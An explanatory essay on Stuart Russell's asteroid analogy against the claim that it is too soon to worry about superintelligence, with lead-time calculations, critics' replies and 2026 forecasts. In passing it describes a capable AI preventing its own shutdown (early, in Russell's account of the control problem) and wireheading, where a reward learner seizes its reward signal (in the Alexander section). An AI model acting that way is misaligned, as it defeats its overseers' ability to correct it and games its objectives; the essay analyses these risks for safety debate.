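# Stuart Russell's asteroid reply to "it's too soon to worry about superintelligence"

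## The objection and Russell's answer

The "too soon" objection is that there is no need to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at making decisions in the real world, because the dangerous systems are still decades away. In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell replies with an analogy about when to start work on a distant danger. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin working on a solution.

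Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded and directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. In October 2019 he adapted the chapter for IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. There he traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot write down completely and correctly everything they care about, so a machine with superhuman abilities and a faulty objective could, without turning malicious, do harm on a global scale that nobody foresaw or could prevent. Russell doesn't think people could rely on switching it off, because a machine that is off cannot reach its objective, and a sufficiently capable one will have taken steps to prevent that. The control problem is how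 to ensure that machines more capable than people act in people's interests and remain under their authority.

### Who said it was too soon

Russell takes his first example from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. The first panel had seventeen members, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), examined how AI might affect a typical North American city over the following fifteen years. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals of their own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. A few pages later, the panel also called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible,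 a different objection that Russell answers separately.

Russell accepts the sentence about an imminent threat, read literally. He said so by e-mail to MIT Technology Review when the panel published, in a story that gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe* reprints. He rejected the conclusion that there is no long-term risk, which he thought the panel had implied by dismissing people with long-term concerns. That inference goes somewhat beyond what the panel wrote. The panel's time frame stopped at 2030, and its members did not think a issue's distance was a general reason to avoid discussing it. In the same overview, AI100 said it was "not too soon" to debate how society should share the wealth that AI may create in the longer term.

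In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had taught at Stanford, was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He argued that a colonised Mars might be crowded and polluted centuries from now, and people might be dying there, but that working on the problem today would not be productive. Evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years off, he said, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

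Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported a version of the comparison about "killer robots" from a conference in San Francisco. In a written answer on Quora, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" instead. He also complained that such fears were already leading policy makers to spend resources on a "phantom" when job losses were the more pressing problem.

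Ng claims that the danger is remote and that nobody knows what useful work on it would look like today. The second claim could be true even of a danger ten years away.

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it has honored for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey, whose wording appears in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent (six people) chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Writing in MIT Technology Review that September, Etzioni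 placed 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the result as evidence that few experts regard AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell was one of the eighty, and he had ticked "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. In Bostrom's survey, more than half of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also noted that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence inevitable. They argued that if a catastrophe more than 25 years away deserves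 no attention, neither do the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Neither survey is strong evidence. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, counts only 29 members of the most-cited list among the 170 people who answered Bostrom's survey, so "more than half" may mean as few as fifteen people. Walsh also finds Etzioni's question ambiguous and its answer categories coarse. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2400, a large difference for anyone deciding when to begin work. In his published response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's book, but he did not address the climate comparison.

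The sceptics' dates were typical of the field, and the dispute was over what follows from such dates. In early 2017 Walsh ran his own survey, asking when computers would match or beat the typical person in most professions. The median AI researcher put the chance at 50 percent by 2061, and the median roboticist by 2065.

### The passage in *Human Compatible*

Russell writes that "sober-minded people" try to calm the public by saying that human-level AI is unlikely for several decades, so there is nothing to worry about. Human-level AI means AI that roughly matches people across all kinds of tasks, and forecasters usually use it as their milestone. Russell thinks the objection fails for two reasons.

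Russell's first answer is that the objection attacks a straw man, because the people raising the alarm never said the danger was close. He quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom says his argument doesn't require a big breakthrough to be near, or any precise prediction of when one might come. Other texts from the period support Russell. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gives later timelines than those of most AI scientists. It argues for starting research early because a good outcome would probably need several decades of research and coordination.

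In chapter 3, Russell predicts that superintelligence is roughly 70 to 80 years away, which from 2019 means around the 2090s. His imaginary asteroid arrives sooner than that. Whatever its flaws, his reply does not depend on believing that superintelligence is imminent.

Still, the straw-man charge shows only that Bostrom's argument survives if superintelligence is not imminent. A sceptic can accept this and say that a danger can be left for later if even the people warning about it think it is decades away. Russell's answer therefore depends on his second point, that a long-term risk can be a reason for concern now. He writes that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends "not just on when the problem will occur" but also on how long people need to prepare a solution and carry it out. The arrival time is the number of years until the danger is present, and the lead time is the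 number of years needed to find a solution and put it in place. Someone who says "too soon" and cites only a forecast of the arrival time has left out the lead time.

Russell answers with an analogy to an asteroid. If people knew that one would hit in 2069, he expects "a worldwide emergency project" to develop some means of countering it. He says they would not wait until 2068, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed". This reason matters more than the asteroid analogy itself. Engineers who knew that a deflection mission took exactly eight years could plan to start in 2061 and work on other things until then. Without such a figure, they cannot tell whether waiting another year would make no difference or would leave them too little time to stop the asteroid.

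The book then gives three real cases, which Russell dropped from the magazine version of the passage. One is that NASA already works on planetary defence, although it says no known asteroid poses a significant risk of impact over the next 100 years. It also estimates that about 74 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 460 feet remain undiscovered. This case is looser than the asteroid of 2069 because no collision is predicted, but that arguably makes it closer to AI, since people are preparing for something that may not happen.

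The second case is climate change, whose catastrophic risks fall later this century. Russell worries that it may already be too late to act against them.

He then concedes that the timing of superhuman AI is harder to predict, but adds that, like nuclear fission, it might arrive considerably sooner than expected. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the prospect of energy from atoms as "moonshine". By Dafoe and Russell's account, Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction less than 24 hours later, and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years. The episode shows that people cannot safely rely on a confident expert forecast of "not for a long time". But one case proves little about how often experts err in that direction, and superhuman AI could also arrive later than expected.

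### Russell's two answers to Ng

Russell answers Ng's comparison separately because he thinks it wrongly implies that nobody is bringing the problem about. Overpopulation on Mars is far off and would be easy to manage, and nobody is trying to move billions of people there. Russell objects that governments and companies already devote huge scientific and technical resources to building ever more capable AI systems, with very little thought about what happens if they succeed. A better analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

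His second answer, which appears only in *Human Compatible*, takes Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars literally. Mars has a carrying capacity of zero, meaning it can support no people unaided, so a single astronaut would overpopulate it. The groups now planning to send a handful of people are in that sense already worrying about overpopulation, which is why they are developing life-support systems. The answer is partly a joke, but it makes the fair point that engineers work on the air supply before the landing.

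Both answers address how remote the problem is, but not Ng's other claim, that he would not know how to work on it productively. Elsewhere, Russell proposes replacing the standard model with a design that does not optimise a fixed objective. If that is a workable research programme, there is something to do today. The two men are also partly talking about different things, since Ng has in mind software that turns evil, while Russell has in mind software that does what people asked for when they asked for the wrong thing.

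Ng did not change his mind. In his later *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Other experts have not reached agreement either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, contrasts the estimates of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. P(doom) is the field's shorthand for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, which Yampolskiy puts at 99 percent and LeCun at effectively zero. Someone may give an estimate near zero because they think the danger is far off or because they think it is imaginary. Some experts clearly continue to dismiss the risk, but it is harder to say how much of that dismissal still rests on timing.

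### The argument in premises

Laid out in order, Russell's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. People may one day build superintelligence, though perhaps not for decades.
2. If they build it before they have solved the control problem, the result could be catastrophic.
3. Solving the control problem and putting the solution in place will take time, and nobody can say in advance how much.
4. The right time to start on a serious problem depends on its lead time as well as its arrival time.
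5. Therefore a distant arrival time does not, by itself, show that it is too soon to start.
6. Therefore work on the control problem should start now.

The asteroid example supports premise 4 well, since it is hard to think of anyone who would defend waiting until 2068. Step 5 follows from premise 4 alone and is enough to defeat the objection as Russell states it. Step 6 is a much stronger claim. It needs the first three premises and an assumption that Russell leaves unstated in the passage, that work done this early can achieve something.

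The asteroid example doesn't support premise 2. Everyone already agrees that a large impact would be a disaster, whereas the danger of superintelligence is much of what the sceptics deny. Russell argues for that danger elsewhere in the book, but a reader who finds those arguments unconvincing can accept steps 4 and 5 without becoming any more worried. The example also provides no evidence about remedies. An emergency project can fail, and the case for replacing the standard model depends on whether the replacement would work.

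## When work on a distant danger has to begin

Russell's point about lead time can be written as an inequality. Suppose the danger will arrive in T years, the work to prepare for it takes S years, and people wait d years before starting. They finish in time only if d + S ≤ T. So the latest safe start is T − S years from now, and if S is greater than T, that date has already passed.

In practice nobody knows S, and often nobody knows T either, so a planner can only work with the probability of being late. This is P(S > T − d), the probability that the lead time exceeds the years left when work begins. If waiting does nothing to shorten S, each year of delay either raises that probability or leaves it unchanged.

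### What a late start costs with an asteroid

Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid heading for it will miss if it reaches the crossing point a few minutes early or late. Engineers can cause that delay or advance by changing the asteroid's speed very slightly, years ahead, and letting the difference build up. Suppose a spacecraft changes the asteroid's speed v by a small amount Δv along its direction of travel. The size of the orbit changes by a fraction of about 2Δv/v. The time an orbit takes grows as the 3/2 power of its size, so it changes by a fraction of about 3Δv/v. After a time t, the asteroid is about 3tΔv from where it would have been. That distance has to be at least Earth's radius R, so Δv has to be at least roughly R/(3t).

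Moving an asteroid off course by Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, requires changing its speed by about 0.13 centimetres per second if the push comes 50 years before impact, 0.7 centimetres per second at ten years and 7 at one year.

These figures indicate only the rough scale. Park and Mazanek's NASA study, *Mission Functionality for Deflecting Earth-Crossing Asteroids/Comets*, cites about 1 centimetre per second for a push a decade before impact. For a hypothetical asteroid pushed 1.84 years before impact, their fuller calculation gives 2.5 centimetres per second, while R/3t gives 3.7. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) compares the factor of three with detailed simulations and warns that it sometimes "fails badly".

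A late start makes deflection even harder if the spacecraft pushes gently and continuously, because it leaves less time to push as well as less time for the change in the asteroid's path to grow. The same paper proposes vaporising an asteroid's surface with a laser, so that the escaping rock pushes the asteroid like a thruster. To move a 325-metre asteroid by two Earth radii, the laser would have to produce 2.3 newtons of thrust for 15 years, about 5 newtons for ten years, or nearly 20 newtons for five years, which is almost nine times the force needed over 15 years.

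The B612 Foundation's *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (2019) describes a simulation of 10,000 asteroids on course to hit Earth. The results confirmed that deflection gets harder the longer people wait, but also showed that ten years can be enough. Some asteroids needed as little as a twentieth of the push that most did, often because they would pass close to a planet first, which magnifies a small change in course. Those close passes also make it hard to predict whether an asteroid will hit.

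Specialists can also roughly estimate the lead time. In Live Science's *Will We Be Able to Deflect an Earthbound Asteroid?*, the NASA scientist David Morrison says ten years is the bare minimum and would mean launching before anyone had studied the target. He considers twenty more realistic. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart thinks fifteen years' warning would be a safe bet, with the orbit changing slowly for three to ten of those years after the push.

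Morrison's longer figure is 20 years, so work on Russell's asteroid, due in 2069, could safely start as late as 2049. Russell is right that nobody should wait until 2068, but his example doesn't show that the work had to begin in 2019. An early start does make the job easier. If building and flying the spacecraft takes ten years, a project that begins in 2049 leaves ten years for the push to shift the asteroid's path, and the push must be 0.7 centimetres per second. A project that began in 2019 would have left forty years and needed a push of about 0.17 centimetres per second.

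### A worked example

Russell argues that work should start at once because nobody can say how long the solution will take. An invented example shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the danger arrives in exactly 50 years, and the solution has a 50 percent chance of taking 10 years, a 30 percent chance of taking 30, a 15 percent chance of taking 45 and a 5 percent chance of taking 60.

People who start now have 50 years, so they will be late only if the work takes 60, which has a 5 percent chance. The risk rises in steps as the start is delayed. The first five years of delay add no risk, because they still leave enough time for work that takes 45 years. After a delay of ten years, only 40 are left, and the chance of being late rises to 20 percent. After 25 years, it is 50 percent.

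A planner who relied on the average lead time of about 24 years would start 26 years from now and be late half the time.

The arrival time could be uncertain too. If it is 15, 50 or 100 years, with chances of 20, 50 and 30 percent regardless of the lead time, the median is still 50 years and the average is later, at 58.

| Delay before starting | Chance of being late, arrival in 50 years | Chance of being late, arrival in 15, 50 or 100 years |
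|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 12.5% |
| 10 years | 20% | 30% |
| 25 years | 50% | 45% |

Most of the added risk for an early starter comes from the one-in-five chance that the danger arrives in 15 years. A forecaster who reports only the median hides that chance. Uncertainty can also reduce the risk for people who start late, as in the last row, where the figure is slightly lower because the danger might take a full century to arrive.

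### The case for waiting

These sums depend on the assumption that a year's work is equally useful whenever somebody does it. Russell's argument depends on it too, though he doesn't state it, and Ng denied it when he said he didn't know how to work on evil AI productively. If nobody knows what a superintelligent system will look like, people who start early may solve the wrong problem.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Financial Times in 2023 that regulating AI was like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet flew. According to CoinGeek's account of the interview, he also called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody had a design that could "even rival a cat" at learning. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he described safe superintelligence as a complicated engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", because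 there was no good design for such a system yet.

A regulator in 1925 probably couldn't have written useful rules for jet engines, but writing rules is only one kind of early work. LeCun's own example also implies that making a technology safe takes a long time. He told TIME that airliners became very safe only after decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, and the magazine's editors added that thousands of passengers died along the way. If AI takes as long, people who wait for a finished design will do most of the work after the danger is present. That is acceptable only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. LeCun himself had not waited, since he said he had thought about the problem for years, and he proposed building systems with fixed objectives that their outputs could not violate.

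The economist Robin Hanson makes a fuller case for delay in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He says people will know more later, and resources saved now will have grown by then. He asks his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, it makes sense to start building a research field only when the time until it is needed is roughly the time it takes to build, and he thought AI was probably at least a century away. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he adds that engineers have usually learned to control systems from detailed knowledge of how those systems perform concrete tasks.

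Suppose, in the worked example, that waiting ten years halves every lead time, to 5, 15, 22.5 or 30 years. If arrival is fixed at 50 years, people who wait are never late, while those who start now are late 5 percent of the time. If arrival is uncertain, people who wait are late 10 percent of the time, still less than the 12.5 percent for those who start now.

But the second result is fragile, because it depends on the case where AI arrives in 15 years and the work, begun in year ten, takes exactly five. If that work takes a month longer, the chance of being late rises from 10 percent to 20. Uncertainty about when AI will arrive also means people have to learn more while they wait. Waiting eliminates the risk when the arrival date is fixed, even if it shortens each lead time by only a third, but when the date is uncertain, people who wait will be late at least 20 percent of the time if waiting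 shortens lead times by less than half.

The comparison is also unfair to people who start now, because it assumes that they learn nothing from ten years of progress in AI. If whatever work they have left in year ten also takes half as long, their chance of being late falls to zero with a fixed arrival date and to 10 percent with an uncertain one, the same as for people who wait. They also finish the ten-year job in year ten, five years before the earliest arrival, while people who wait finish it on the last possible day. Starting now costs five extra years of wages, some of which may pay for research that turns out to be useless.

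Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who once shared a blog with Hanson, expected a single AI to improve so quickly that nobody could influence it once the process began. Hanson grants that people who believe this have to act early, because they can't tell how early is early enough. If AI could come in one jump, an average wait of two centuries would still mean a half-percent chance of it arriving next year, and on that assumption, he says, "I guess we better do something". But he thinks such a jump is unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small steps. He therefore expects AI to take a long time, with an uncertainty of about 10 percent in how long, and to show concrete signs of trouble before it is too late.

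So Hanson's advice depends on T being long and fairly predictable. Someone who sees even a modest chance of an early arrival can agree with him about how innovation usually works and still have reason to start.

### Which work is worth doing early

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), agrees with much of the case for delay. He calls the problem nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. A researcher might spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on work that others would have done anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

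Ord then describes work that is more valuable when done early. One kind is course setting, which means finding out which problems matter and moving people onto them, since an error does more damage the longer it lasts. Another is improving the skills of people and organisations, who then have more years to use them. A third is growth, such as recruiting others to a cause. Ord estimates that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. By comparison, money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, so Hanson's savings alone would not halve any lead time in ten years.

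Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. Ord is least sure of this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knows involve delays of a couple of years at most.

The same disagreement appears in the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a forum post written in reply to Hanson. One commenter argues that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, so society can save them for a large effort once it sees the danger approaching. Others doubt that such an effort can make up for having less time. One says that fifty mediocre physicists would not have found general relativity in place of Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found it fifty times as fast. Another guesses that the output of a software project grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number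 of programmers. By that formula, finishing a hundred-person project in half the time would take ten thousand people. The formula fits badly where a single breakthrough would be enough, because many small teams can each try for one independently.

The post's author thinks the safest approaches may require answers to hard philosophical problems, and that it would be "pretty hopeless" to start only after a clear ten-year warning. The author adds that a funder can save money for later but not researchers, because someone who stays out of the field today does not give it an extra expert later.

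None of this shows that early technical research can succeed, a question Scott Alexander takes up in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* (2015). According to the forum thread *SSC Discussion*, the essay starts from the premises that people will eventually build human-level AI unless they destroy themselves first, that they will then build AI far above that level, and that their existence will depend on its goals. Alexander spends most of the essay arguing that useful research is possible now and that it would be unwise to wait for an obvious need. One of his examples is wireheading, in which a machine that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal and ignores the task. Researchers can study wireheading without knowing how a future system will work, provided that it learns from rewards. The example is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done, but it doesn't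 show how much of the whole problem can be studied this way.

A mixed plan starts small and grows as people learn more. In the worked example, a team might spend the first ten years on research worth a tenth of what the same research would be worth later. By year ten, it would have done one year's worth of the ten-year job. The remaining nine years' worth would take four and a half years, so the team would finish half a year before the earliest arrival and could absorb the one-month delay that would ruin the plan to wait.

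Some work on planetary defence can begin before anyone has found a dangerous asteroid. *Mitigation*, a chapter in a US National Academies report on the asteroid hazard, discusses nuclear explosives as a last resort when time is short. The slowest parts to develop are a container for the device and a fuse that works at very high approach speeds. If engineers designed and tested these in advance, they could cut the time from decision to launch by a factor of perhaps 100.

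Even the commenter who wants to save resources says a few people should work now on any problem society will eventually have to face, so that somebody can raise the alarm. The remaining dispute is about how large the early effort should be. An asteroid on a known collision course justifies an emergency project, but AI's arrival is uncertain, so it may justify only a modest start, with room to expand.

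### Arrival and lead times in December 2026

The people in this dispute were mostly arguing about a danger several decades away. In a 2014 essay, Ord relied on surveys that gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. He recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, which on his timetable ended in 2024, followed by more direct research.

Forecasts for advanced AI have moved closer since then. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five. He also draws on an essay by Helen Toner about how the debate has changed. People with "long" timelines used to see no sign of advanced AI within 30 years and thought it too early to work on controlling it. Many now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

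Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, and forecasters who underestimated progress on test scores may still expect superintelligence too early.

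Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he says he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published later that month. He gave 2040 as his median for full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His earlier median, for the automation of remote work alone, was 2045.

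Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that is doubling the pace of science and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80 percent interval runs from three years to a hundred. These forecasts are for different events, none of which is exactly the arrival of superintelligence, so the dates differ partly because the definitions do.

Ord's forecast can replace the invented arrival times in the worked example. He gives about a 20 percent chance that transformative AI comes within five years, so a five-year project that starts now has about a 20 percent chance of being late. If it starts in 2033, it finishes in 2038 and has a 50 percent chance of being late. Ord also rejects waiting for narrower forecasts, because he thinks they are unlikely to narrow until the events are close, when only crude responses will remain.

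Toby Ord thinks some people should still work on long projects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. He wants people to specialise, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date.

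Hanson's test for when to build a field now leads to a different conclusion from the one he reached in 2019. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes about a decade to build and AI may arrive in one or two decades, the timescales roughly match. Anyone who still expects AI to take a century can apply the same test and decide to wait.

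Lead time is much harder to estimate, since no survey or market provides a figure for it. The evidence is about how well current methods work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reports that alignment training, which aims to give a model the goals and character its developers want, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That suggests the control problem still needs substantial work, but it doesn't show how long the work will take. It also weakens the claim that there is nothing to study yet. Researchers can now test their methods on working systems, as Hanson wanted, although a superintelligent system may differ from these in ways that matter.

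If the work takes ten years, it had to start by 2020 to be ready by Patel's date, and would have to start by 2028 for Ord's median and by 2030 for Erdil's. If it takes twenty years, all three starting dates have passed. People who expect it to take twenty years have reason to look for ways to shorten the work or delay superintelligence, and Wiblin reports that Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence.

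## The message from arriving aliens

In November 2013, six years before *Human Compatible* came out, Russell gave a non-technical talk to an audience of mostly retired people at Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. He recalls in the book's first chapter that he asked them to imagine a superior alien civilisation giving notice that it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. He writes that the word "pandemonium" doesn't begin to describe what would follow, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

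Russell had just offered the audience five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future. The first was everyone dying, perhaps from an asteroid impact. The others were a cure for ageing, faster-than-light travel, a visit from superior aliens, and superintelligent AI. He chose AI, partly because it would help people avoid physical catastrophes. So in 2013 he was using the asteroid as an example of a disaster that AI might help prevent.

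At Dulwich, Russell used the analogy to make a point about indifference more than timing. He contrasted how people would react to a message from arriving aliens with how they react to the prospect of superintelligent AI, and left the audience to wonder why the reactions differed. One answer is that people would believe the aliens, while many don't believe the forecasts about AI. Russell said that superintelligent AI was much more likely to arrive than aliens, but that isn't quite the right comparison, because once the message has come, the aliens are almost certainly on their way.

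In 2014 Russell reused the idea in an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. The Huffington Post published it on 19 April, and The Independent published a version on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. This version of the idea adds a reply from humanity. The aliens announce that they will arrive in a few decades, and the four scientists ask whether people would just reply, "call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". The blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes a wording in which the aliens send a "text message".

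The reply puts off all preparation until the aliens land, which is even later than waiting until 2068 to prepare for an asteroid due in 2069. The scientists thought this was "more or less what is happening with AI", though they named four non-profit institutes where serious research had begun. They also left open whether the visit would turn out well or badly, calling AI potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity.

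For a later talk, Russell turned the exchange into a pair of e-mails, which he prints in the book. In the first, aliens write from an address on Sirius to humanity at the United Nations, warning that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. The second is an automatic out-of-office reply. The reply fits his complaint that AI researchers had given little or no thought to what would happen if they succeeded. It is less fair to people who say "too soon", because they have considered the warning and decided to wait.

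### Harris and the fifty-year notice

In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris used the message to answer the "too soon" objection. He said the most common reassurance he heard from AI researchers was that superintelligence was probably 50 or 100 years away, and he repeated Ng's line about Mars without naming Ng. Harris called this reassurance a non sequitur because nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely, which is also Russell's point about lead time.

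He then credited Russell with the analogy and gave his own version of the message, in which the aliens say they will arrive in 50 years and add, "Get ready." He asked whether people would just count down the months until the mothership landed. Moments earlier, he had shown the audience 50 years laid out in months, only 600 in all, and pointed out how many had passed since the iPhone appeared.

Fifty years is the upper end of Russell's range and also one of the dates that Harris attributes to the sceptics, so Harris can accept their forecast and still argue for urgency. But the message also presents the arrival as certain, and Harris had spent much of the talk arguing that superintelligence will come. He assumes that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest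 possible. On those assumptions, he thinks, only something that destroyed civilisation could prevent superintelligence. Someone who rejects any of them can object that the analogy treats an uncertain arrival as certain.

A similar difficulty affects Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*, which credits the 2014 message to Hawking alone. The article uses the message to answer experts who talk as if "not soon" meant "never". The analogy works against people who have confused the two, but not against the quarter of Etzioni's respondents who chose "never", because it assumes they are wrong.

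### Yudkowsky's schedule test

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most detailed use of the analogy in a 2017 essay arguing that people will never get a clear, agreed warning that human-level AI is close. He was replying to those who wanted to put off work on AI safety because they thought the technology was too distant for productive work. He wrote that, in practice, they were proposing to wait for some unspecified event that would make it clear to everybody that it was time to begin.

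He credits his first objection to Russell. Suppose people pick up radio signals from space, find a spaceship with their telescopes and know that aliens will land in thirty years. They would start thinking about it that day. They wouldn't casually say that nothing could be done until the ship was closer without first spending two hours, or even five minutes, trying to think of something. The telescopes are a useful addition because they let people check the aliens' message for themselves.

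Yudkowsky then says that in a more sensible world, somebody would ask anyone who still wants to do nothing yet to provide a schedule of what people should do and how many years before the landing they should start each task. He thinks a person who has a schedule may have good reasons for waiting, but one who doesn't is procrastinating and probably hasn't looked very hard for things to do today.

He also borrows the economist Bryan Caplan's idea of a "missing mood". Someone who had really searched for a way to prepare for the aliens and found none ought to be alarmed, and might ask whether anybody else had an idea. If they are calm instead, that suggests they never searched.

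The schedule sets out the latest point at which each piece of work could safely start. Among the sceptics, Hanson comes close to providing one, since he has a rule for when to start building a research field. LeCun named a trigger, a design that could learn about as well as a cat, but a schedule would also need to include how many years might remain after that and what work would begin. Ng's comparison with Mars provides neither a date nor a trigger.

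The test is good at exposing people who haven't thought about the question, but it can't show that early work would succeed. Somebody might search honestly for two hours, find nothing worth doing and be right. It also seems fair to ask people who want to start now for a schedule. Yudkowsky partly meets that demand. He cites three published research agendas. He also advises anyone who plans to work on the problem later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can for making advanced AI safe, do some useful work on it, and publish it even if it isn't good enough. That takes little effort, so even someone who agrees with Hanson could do it.

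A larger difficulty is that a schedule for the aliens counts back from a known landing date, and Yudkowsky argues in the rest of his essay that we won't have one for AI. He notes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people who don't know how to build something tend to say "fifty years" whether it is fifty years away or two. He picked striking failures, and he grants that other people who said "decades" were right.

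Without a date, a schedule for AI would have to depend on events, such as a machine passing some test, and Yudkowsky expects people to dispute what every such event means. He draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. He argues that a fire alarm gets people out of a building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. A spaceship seen through a telescope would work in the same way, so his analogy includes a kind of public alarm that he believes people will never have with AI.

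Russell's argument still holds without a date for superintelligence. His example shows that thirty years' notice is a bad reason to do nothing, and without a date nobody can safely plan to start at the last moment. But sceptics have a reasonable reply. People would act at once partly because they could see the alien ship, whereas there is no equally conclusive evidence about superintelligence, and forecasters still interpret the signs differently.

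Yudkowsky also predicts that a society that foolishly ignores thirty years' notice will not behave well when it gets an uncertain sign that only five years remain. This looks too pessimistic as a general rule. The growth of the AI governance field suggests that some people do respond to uncertain signs, although their response is small compared with the effort going into building AI.

### Hinton's invasion fleet

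Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, has used aliens to make more than one point. In The Spectator's *We may be history* (2023), he says it is as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised it "because they speak very good English". In this version there is no warning and no time left to prepare, so the remark has little bearing on when to start. It does fit Yudkowsky's worry that people could miss the arrival as it happened.

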